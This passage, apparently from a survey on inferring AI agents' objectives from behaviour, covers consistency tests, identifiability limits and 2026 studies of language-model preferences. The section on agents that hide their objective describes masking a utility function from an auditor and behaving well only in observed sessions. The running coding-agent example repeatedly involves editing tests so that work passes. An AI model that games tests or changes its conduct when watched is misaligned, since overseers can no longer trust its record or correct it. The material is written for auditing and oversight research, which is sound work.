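Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes replacing such partial checks with tests that are exact. Each comes from a theorem stating that behaviour passes the test if and only if some objective or set of beliefs explains it. If a model passes, no other test of the same data could show that it was irrational in the relevant sense. Andrews discusses three:

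- **Probabilities.** By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, a set of stated probabilities is consistent exactly when nobody can combine bets against it into a guaranteed profit. Suppose the coding agent knows that either the code or the test is wrong, but not both, and gives these probabilities of 70% and 40%. Someone who bets 50 cents against each at those prices gains 5 cents whichever is wrong. The size of this profit measures the inconsistency.
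- **Preferences.** Afriat's theorem says when a utility function can explain a set of purchases. If none can, the auditor can calculate how far to shrink the budgets before the contradictions disappear. Andrews cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 on this measure, where 1 normally means that no shrinking is necessary. But those tests involved only two goods and relatively few budgets, which makes contradictions less likely.
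- **Beliefs and preferences together.** Federico Echenique and Kota Saito proved a similar theorem for investments with uncertain payoffs. It tests whether a single set of beliefs and a single utility function can explain all the choices. Andrews found no study that had applied this test to language models.

These tests support only the premise that the model has an objective to compare with the intended one. They don't show that the objective is good because, as Andrews emphasises, a model can be perfectly consistent in pursuing something terrible.

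An auditor can answer the sceptic by claiming only that the inferred objective might describe a model's behaviour on one task, with one kind of prompt, and by reporting how much of that behaviour it explains. In Yamin and colleagues' study, the inferred costs of imperfectly consistent models still helped predict the benefits of instructions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly recommends treating consistency tests as diagnostics of a particular trained system, because the results vary with the prompt, the model version and the subject.

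Consistency tests become unreliable when the log doesn't show the agent's real options. Suppose the coding agent always prefers fixing to editing and editing to asking. The operator's records list pairs of options, but in the sessions listed as "fix or ask", the agent had no write access to the code and could only ask. The log then shows it choosing fixing over editing, editing over asking, and asking over fixing. The auditor sees a cycle even though the agent's preferences are consistent. An auditor can also mistake an inconsistent agent for a consistent one when menus depend on preferences, as in the food delivery example, because the record then can't reveal the inconsistency.

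### Agents that choose so as to hide their objective

An agent that knows it is being observed might choose actions that mislead the auditor. Krishnamurthy analyses how a radar could do this when an adversary is trying to infer its utility function. The adversary uses Afriat's theorem, which turns the radar's actions into inequalities that any compatible utility function must satisfy. The radar's true utility function normally satisfies them by some margin, and the larger the margin, the more confidently the adversary can identify it.

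The radar therefore chooses actions that reduce this margin by a set amount while losing as little performance as possible. In the simulations Krishnamurthy cites, a small loss of performance was enough to largely hide the utility function. The calculation requires both the radar's utility function and the adversary's method, and nobody has shown that language models can carry out such a calculation. Still, an auditor can't assume that hiding an objective requires a large loss of performance.

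The masked actions still satisfy the inequalities, but only barely, so the true utility remains in the set of compatible utilities, near its edge. An observer who picks a typical member of the set may therefore be far from the true utility. This is another reason to prefer bounds to a single estimate when the agent may be acting strategically.

A language model that can tell when someone is watching could use a simpler strategy, which is to change its behavior only then. Suppose an auditor observes one in ten of the coding agent's sessions, and the agent never edits tests in those. The auditor sees it fix the code 80% of the time and ask 20% of the time, and infers a weight of zero for editing. By the agent's own standard, giving up editing lowers the value of a session from log 7 to log 5, a loss of 0.34, but the average loss over all its sessions is only 0.03. If the agent can't tell which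 sessions the auditor observes, it has to give up editing tests in all of them to get the same inferred weight of zero.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that recent models often recognise when they are being tested. They suggest this may matter less in their study because the models had to do the work they chose, and because it was far from obvious which choice would look best. The second reason is persuasive for a choice between sorting 20 words and sorting 40. It is much weaker for a safety audit, because a coding agent can easily guess that the auditor doesn't want it to tamper with tests.

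Auditors can look for this kind of deception by comparing choices in tests with choices in ordinary use, as Suleymanov suggests for measuring compliance. But logs are least complete in ordinary use, and auditors can mistake a change in the available options for dishonesty. Suppose someone is always on call during the audit but only half the time in deployment. An honest coding agent whose three options have weights of 4, 2 and 1, with 1 for asking a person, asks in 14% of audit sessions and 7% of deployment sessions. An auditor who didn't know that the person was often unavailable in deployment might conclude that the agent asks for help mainly when it is being watched.

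## Predicting an agent from its inferred objective

An observer can forecast an agent's choices without knowing its objective if nothing changes. If the coding agent fixed the code in 26 of its last 42 sessions, edited the test in 13 and asked a person in 3, those proportions are a good forecast for the next 42, as long as the model, its permissions and the on-call rota stay the same. The observer needs to know the objective when the agent gets different options or its actions start to have different effects.

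### Two agents with the same habits

Many combinations of preference and opportunity would produce this log. For example, two agents might both give fixing a weight of 4 and editing a weight of 2. The reluctant agent can always ask a person but gives asking a weight of only 0.46. The eager agent gives asking a weight of 15 but has someone to ask in only one session in ten. Both ask in 7% of sessions.

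Their behaviour can diverge once the operator changes something:

| Change | Reluctant agent asks | Eager agent asks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 7% |
| Nobody is ever on call | 0% | 0% |
| Tests become read-only | 10% | 8% |
| Someone is always on call | 7% | 71% |

An observer who relied only on the agent's habits would predict that it will ask in 7% of sessions when someone is always on call. This is right for the reluctant agent only because nothing has changed for it. In general, if asking was available in a fraction q of the logged sessions, the agent will ask in 1/(14q) of sessions once asking is always available. An observer who knows nothing about q can therefore predict only that the share will be between 7% and 100%.

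Testing a forecast under new conditions helps only if the conditions affect something the two accounts disagree about. With read-only tests, the observer would need about 1,000 sessions to have a good chance of telling the agents apart. If someone is on call and the agent knows it, ten sessions are enough. The probability that the reluctant agent would ask four or more times in ten sessions is below 1%, as is the probability that the eager agent would ask fewer than four times.

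### Unknown beliefs about new situations

These forecasts assume that the agent knows what its actions will do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies what an observer can predict without knowing the agent's beliefs. It assumes that the agent acts as if it had a world model, a set of cause-and-effect relationships from which it works out the consequences of each decision, and that it picks the decision with the best expected result. It also assumes that the agent is grounded, meaning that its model gives the right probabilities for the effects of every decision in the environment where the observer watched it. The observer sees the circumstances, the decisions and the resulting utility, but not the model.

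Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Blood pressure has two possible readings, 0 and 1. There are five equally common types of patient, and neither the AI nor the observer can see a patient's type:

| Type | Blood pressure | Treatment 0 works | Treatment 1 works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
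| 5 | 0 | No | No |

Treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so the AI prefers treatment 1 overall. Now suppose the AI has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to 1. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4. Types 2, 3 and 5 now have a reading that they never had in the data, and two world models that fit the data equally well disagree about them:

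- In one model, treatment 1 now works for types 3 and 5, and treatment 0 works for none of the three. Overall, treatment 1 works for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%.
- In the other, treatment 0 works for all three types and treatment 1 for none. Overall, treatment 0 works for 80% and treatment 1 for 40%.

The AI's choice depends on which model it has, and the observer has no way to find out from the data.

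The observer can still bound the AI's preference gap, which is the success rate the AI expects from treatment 1 minus the rate it expects from treatment 0. Types 1 and 4 contribute 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to the gap. The other 60% of patients could contribute anything from −0.6 to 0.6, so the gap lies between −0.4 and 0.8. This range includes both negative and positive values, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

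More generally, suppose an intervention sets a variable to the value z, the decision doesn't affect that variable, and the outcome Y is either 0 or 1. The observer can rule out decision d* exactly when some other decision d satisfies

P(Y = 1 and z | d) − P(Y = 1 and z | d*) > 1 − P(z).

The left side is the advantage of d among cases that already had the value z, and the right side is the share of cases that didn't. If 90% of the original patients had shown a reading of 1, with the same success rates among them, the advantage of treatment 1 would have been 0.45. That exceeds 0.1, so the observer could have predicted that the AI would not choose treatment 0.

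The bounds can also narrow if the observer watches the agent in several environments where it is grounded, or knows more about what causes what. Weaker assumptions widen them. The table shows the lowest possible advantage of each treatment in the AI's model. A positive number would rule out the other treatment.

| Assumption | Treatment 1 over 0 | Treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The world model fits the data exactly | −0.40 | −0.80 |
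| Its probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 (total variation distance) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI pursues a proxy that counts at least 90% of real successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The proxy has no known relation to real success | −1 | −1 |

The observer also learns nothing if it knows that something about blood pressure has changed but not what. Bellot and colleagues prove that no past behaviour could then rule out any decision.

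The theorems are illustrated with invented numbers, but they apply directly to the coding agent. Suppose the operator assigns a reviewer to read every edited test. Whether the agent keeps editing tests depends on what it expects the reviewer to do. No logged session had a reviewer, so P(z) is zero, the left side of the condition is zero and the right side is one. The observer therefore can't rule out any action, however long the log is.

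### An objective or a flawed way of pursuing it

Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent pursues its objective well, given its beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They use the term "planner" for whatever turns a reward function into behaviour, including all of the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer has to infer both the planner and the reward function from the behaviour alone.

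Any reward function can explain any behaviour, because there is always a planner that would produce that behaviour regardless of the reward. If the coding agent always fixes the code, for example, all of these explanations fit:

- The agent wants nothing and fixes the code by reflex.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for fixing the code and always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent gets a reward of −1 for fixing the code and always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

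A preference for simple explanations doesn't eliminate the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation of the behaviour contains enough information to reproduce that behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the behaviour's own shortest description. The three explanations above add only a few lines to that description. A realistic account of someone's goals and biases needs more, because it also has to separate mistakes from preferences. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the length, so the opposite of the true objective is always about as simple as the true one.

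The argument isn't fully rigorous, since program length depends on the programming language and nobody has settled which languages are reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann call their main claims about simplicity semi-formal. They had human preferences in mind, but the argument doesn't rely on the agent being human.

This ambiguity matters less for prediction than for other purposes. An agent that wants the opposite and always plans backwards behaves the same way in every environment as one with the original objective and planner, so both explanations give the same forecasts. The forecasts differ if the planner changes. Suppose an update makes the coding agent with weights of 4, 2 and 1 better at achieving its objective. If it wants to fix the code and the update halves its noise, it will fix the code in 76% of sessions instead of 57%. If it actually prefers asking and has been choosing backwards,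 correcting this reverses the weights to 1, 2 and 4, and it will ask in 57% of sessions. The ambiguity also matters to anyone who wants to act on the agent's behalf. Whatever they do, some reward function that fits the behaviour gives them at least half the worst possible regret.

The main reply is that observers don't need to consider every conceivable planner. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about the planner or the reward, which it can't get from behaviour alone. They note that people often agree on when someone is irrational, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

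When only a few flaws are plausible, observing the agent in a new environment can help show which one it has. In the longer version of the example, the coding agent can submit its work untested or run the tests first. If it runs them in only half of its sessions, it may plan ahead but dislike running tests, with a reward of −1.95 for doing so. Or it may be indifferent to running tests and not think about what comes next. If the operator forbids editing tests, a failing test becomes less valuable to the agent that plans ahead, so that agent runs the tests in only 42% of sessions, while the short-sighted agent still runs them in half.

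Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, apply this approach to language models playing three games in which private gain conflicts with a common good. Their utility function has terms for the player's own payoff, the other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. They simultaneously estimate how much the model discounts the future, how often it plans only one step ahead, how precisely it picks the best option, how strongly it tends to repeat its last action, and how often it chooses without regard to value.

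This joint model predicted held-out choices better than models that assumed optimal planning or allowed fewer flaws. Models fitted in one game also had some success in predicting choices in the others. This transfer between games is evidence against the explanation that the players want nothing, because a reflex learned in one game doesn't predict choices in another. The reversed explanation would transfer equally well, so this evidence doesn't count against it. Abels and colleagues exclude that explanation by assumption, because none of the flaws on their list would make a player seek out what it likes least.

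### Agents that are still learning

The coding agent may still be learning how useful its options are. If it doesn't yet know how quickly people reply, its early choices are poor evidence of what it will do later. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) analyse an observer who watches such an agent. The agent learns the reward for each action it takes, but the observer sees only the actions.

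The analysis covers two kinds of learner. A no-regret learner can explore in any way, as long as its average shortfall from the best fixed action shrinks towards zero. A Boltzmann learner follows the logit rule using its current estimates of the rewards, which converge to the true rewards.

If a no-regret learner faces the same decision repeatedly, the observer can guess that the agent's last action is the best one. These guesses copy the agent's choices one step late, so their total shortfall is at most 1 more than the agent's guaranteed limit. But no method can always recover the sizes of the rewards, because for every method there is a no-regret learner for which the average error doesn't shrink. For example, an agent that settles on fixing the code leaves the same record whether asking is nearly as good or far worse. The observer's guess only repeats the agent's last choice, so it doesn't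 predict what the agent would do if it could no longer fix the code.

A Boltzmann learner reveals more because it keeps choosing worse options some of the time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that an observer can estimate its rewards by finding the values for which the logit rule matches the share of each choice in the log so far. The observer needs to know the noise level and the sum of the rewards, which fixes their zero point. Early mistakes distort the estimate but gradually lose their influence. Suppose the coding agent chooses equally among its three options for 210 sessions and then switches to weights of 4, 2 and 1. The estimated weights are 1.9, 1.3 and 1 after 210 sessions from the switch, and 3.4, 1.8 and 1 after 2,100. Discarding the early sessions would correct the estimate sooner, but the observer would have to know when the agent stopped learning.

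Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture but have not proved that, for Boltzmann learners, the observer's estimates will identify the best action and will match the agent's choice probabilities.

### Measured preferences and language models' behaviour

The auditing studies fitted utilities to language models' choices between described outcomes, and those utilities predicted further choices of the same kind very well. Several studies from 2026 test whether the utilities also predict what the models do in other settings.

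*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) measured five unnamed frontier models' preferences among 72 potential donation recipients. When users asked which of two recipients to donate to, the models' advice followed these preferences almost exactly, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they preferred less. However, asking a model which recipient a user should support is very close to asking which one it prefers, so predicting its advice goes only slightly beyond the original measurement.

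The preferences were much less useful for predicting how well the models performed tasks. In one test, the models answered reading-comprehension questions after they were told that correct answers would earn money for a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money went to an entity they preferred, one was less accurate, and two showed no significant difference. The largest improvement was from 88.9% to 89.5%, or about 64 of 9,427 questions. On longer tasks that involved using tools or solving security challenges, the researchers found no effect in any model, but they compared only ten entities and could have missed a small effect.

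*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a more direct test. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. The model had ranked that outcome either high or low. Language models that didn't know which outcome each entry would fund judged the entries in pairs. Entries written for outcomes the model had ranked high won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%, so any average effect is probably small.

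The same judges could detect differences in effort. When the prompt stressed the importance of doing well, the entry won 77% of the time against one written without that encouragement. When winning would fund something harmful, the entry won only 40.5% of the time against one with no stated outcome. The models responded to some consequences, but their own ranking of outcomes didn't predict how hard they worked.

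Other evidence is mixed. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that encouraging prompts consistently raised models' self-reported motivation, but raised effort and performance only for some models and prompts. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models persisted for different lengths of time in an agentic task leading to a donation, depending on who would receive the money. That conflicts with the null result on longer tasks, though persistence and success are different measures.

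Slama and colleagues suggest two explanations for the weak link between the models' preferences and their performance. Training to be helpful may override the preferences, which could still appear in ambiguous situations or in models with less of that training. Or the preferences may be shallow associations from the training data that have little effect on behaviour. The experiments don't show which explanation is right, and an operator would want to know before giving a model unfamiliar work.

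Utilities seem to predict an agent's decisions better when the observer infers them from similar decisions. Abels and colleagues also estimated preferences from 15 standard tests of attitudes such as altruism and concern about inequality. These estimates didn't consistently predict play in the three games, whereas estimates from one game helped predict play in the others.

### Testing goals and beliefs in a grid world

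In a small artificial world, researchers can change the environment and check what an agent's goal was. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. An observer of these runs couldn't tell whether the model fetched the key only to open the door or also had collecting keys as a goal.

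The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards it, whereas a model whose only objective was to reach the goal would ignore the key unless it lay on the way. In another grid, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. An observer who inferred the model's objective from the runs with a door would have missed its tendency to pick up useless keys unless they had thought to test for it.

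A wasted move can also result from a mistaken belief about the grid. To check this, the researchers trained probes, small classifiers that reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. Averaged over grid sizes and layouts, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right in the reconstructed one. Some of these matches must be coincidences, because there are only four possible moves and the reconstructions were often vague about where the model and the goal were. Still, the result suggests that many of the errors came from mistaken beliefs about the grid and not from a different goal.

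Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, used IRL on the same model in a grid with a key and a door. They inferred how much the model valued each state and used these values to predict moves they had set aside. The predictions were right 29% of the time for moves the model made without reasoning first and 45% for moves it made after reasoning, compared with 25% for random guessing. The method worked much better on a perfect planner's moves, so it could capture sensible behaviour in this grid.

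They also measured how much value each move lost compared with the best move, given the model's apparent beliefs and inferred values. This belief-action gap averaged 0.47 without reasoning and 0.27 after reasoning, even though the probes located the model's position less accurately after reasoning. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and moved that way anyway. The size of the gap is hard to interpret because the inferred values predicted fewer than half of the moves, so a move that looks inconsistent may be consistent with values that IRL failed to recover.

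The model's unfinished reasoning gave a better forecast. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced the model to choose a move. The model gave its eventual move an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the final quarter. In half of the decisions, its preferred move stopped changing before the midpoint. This method requires access to the model while it is running and predicts only its next move, so it can't replace an objective for predicting what the agent would do with different options.
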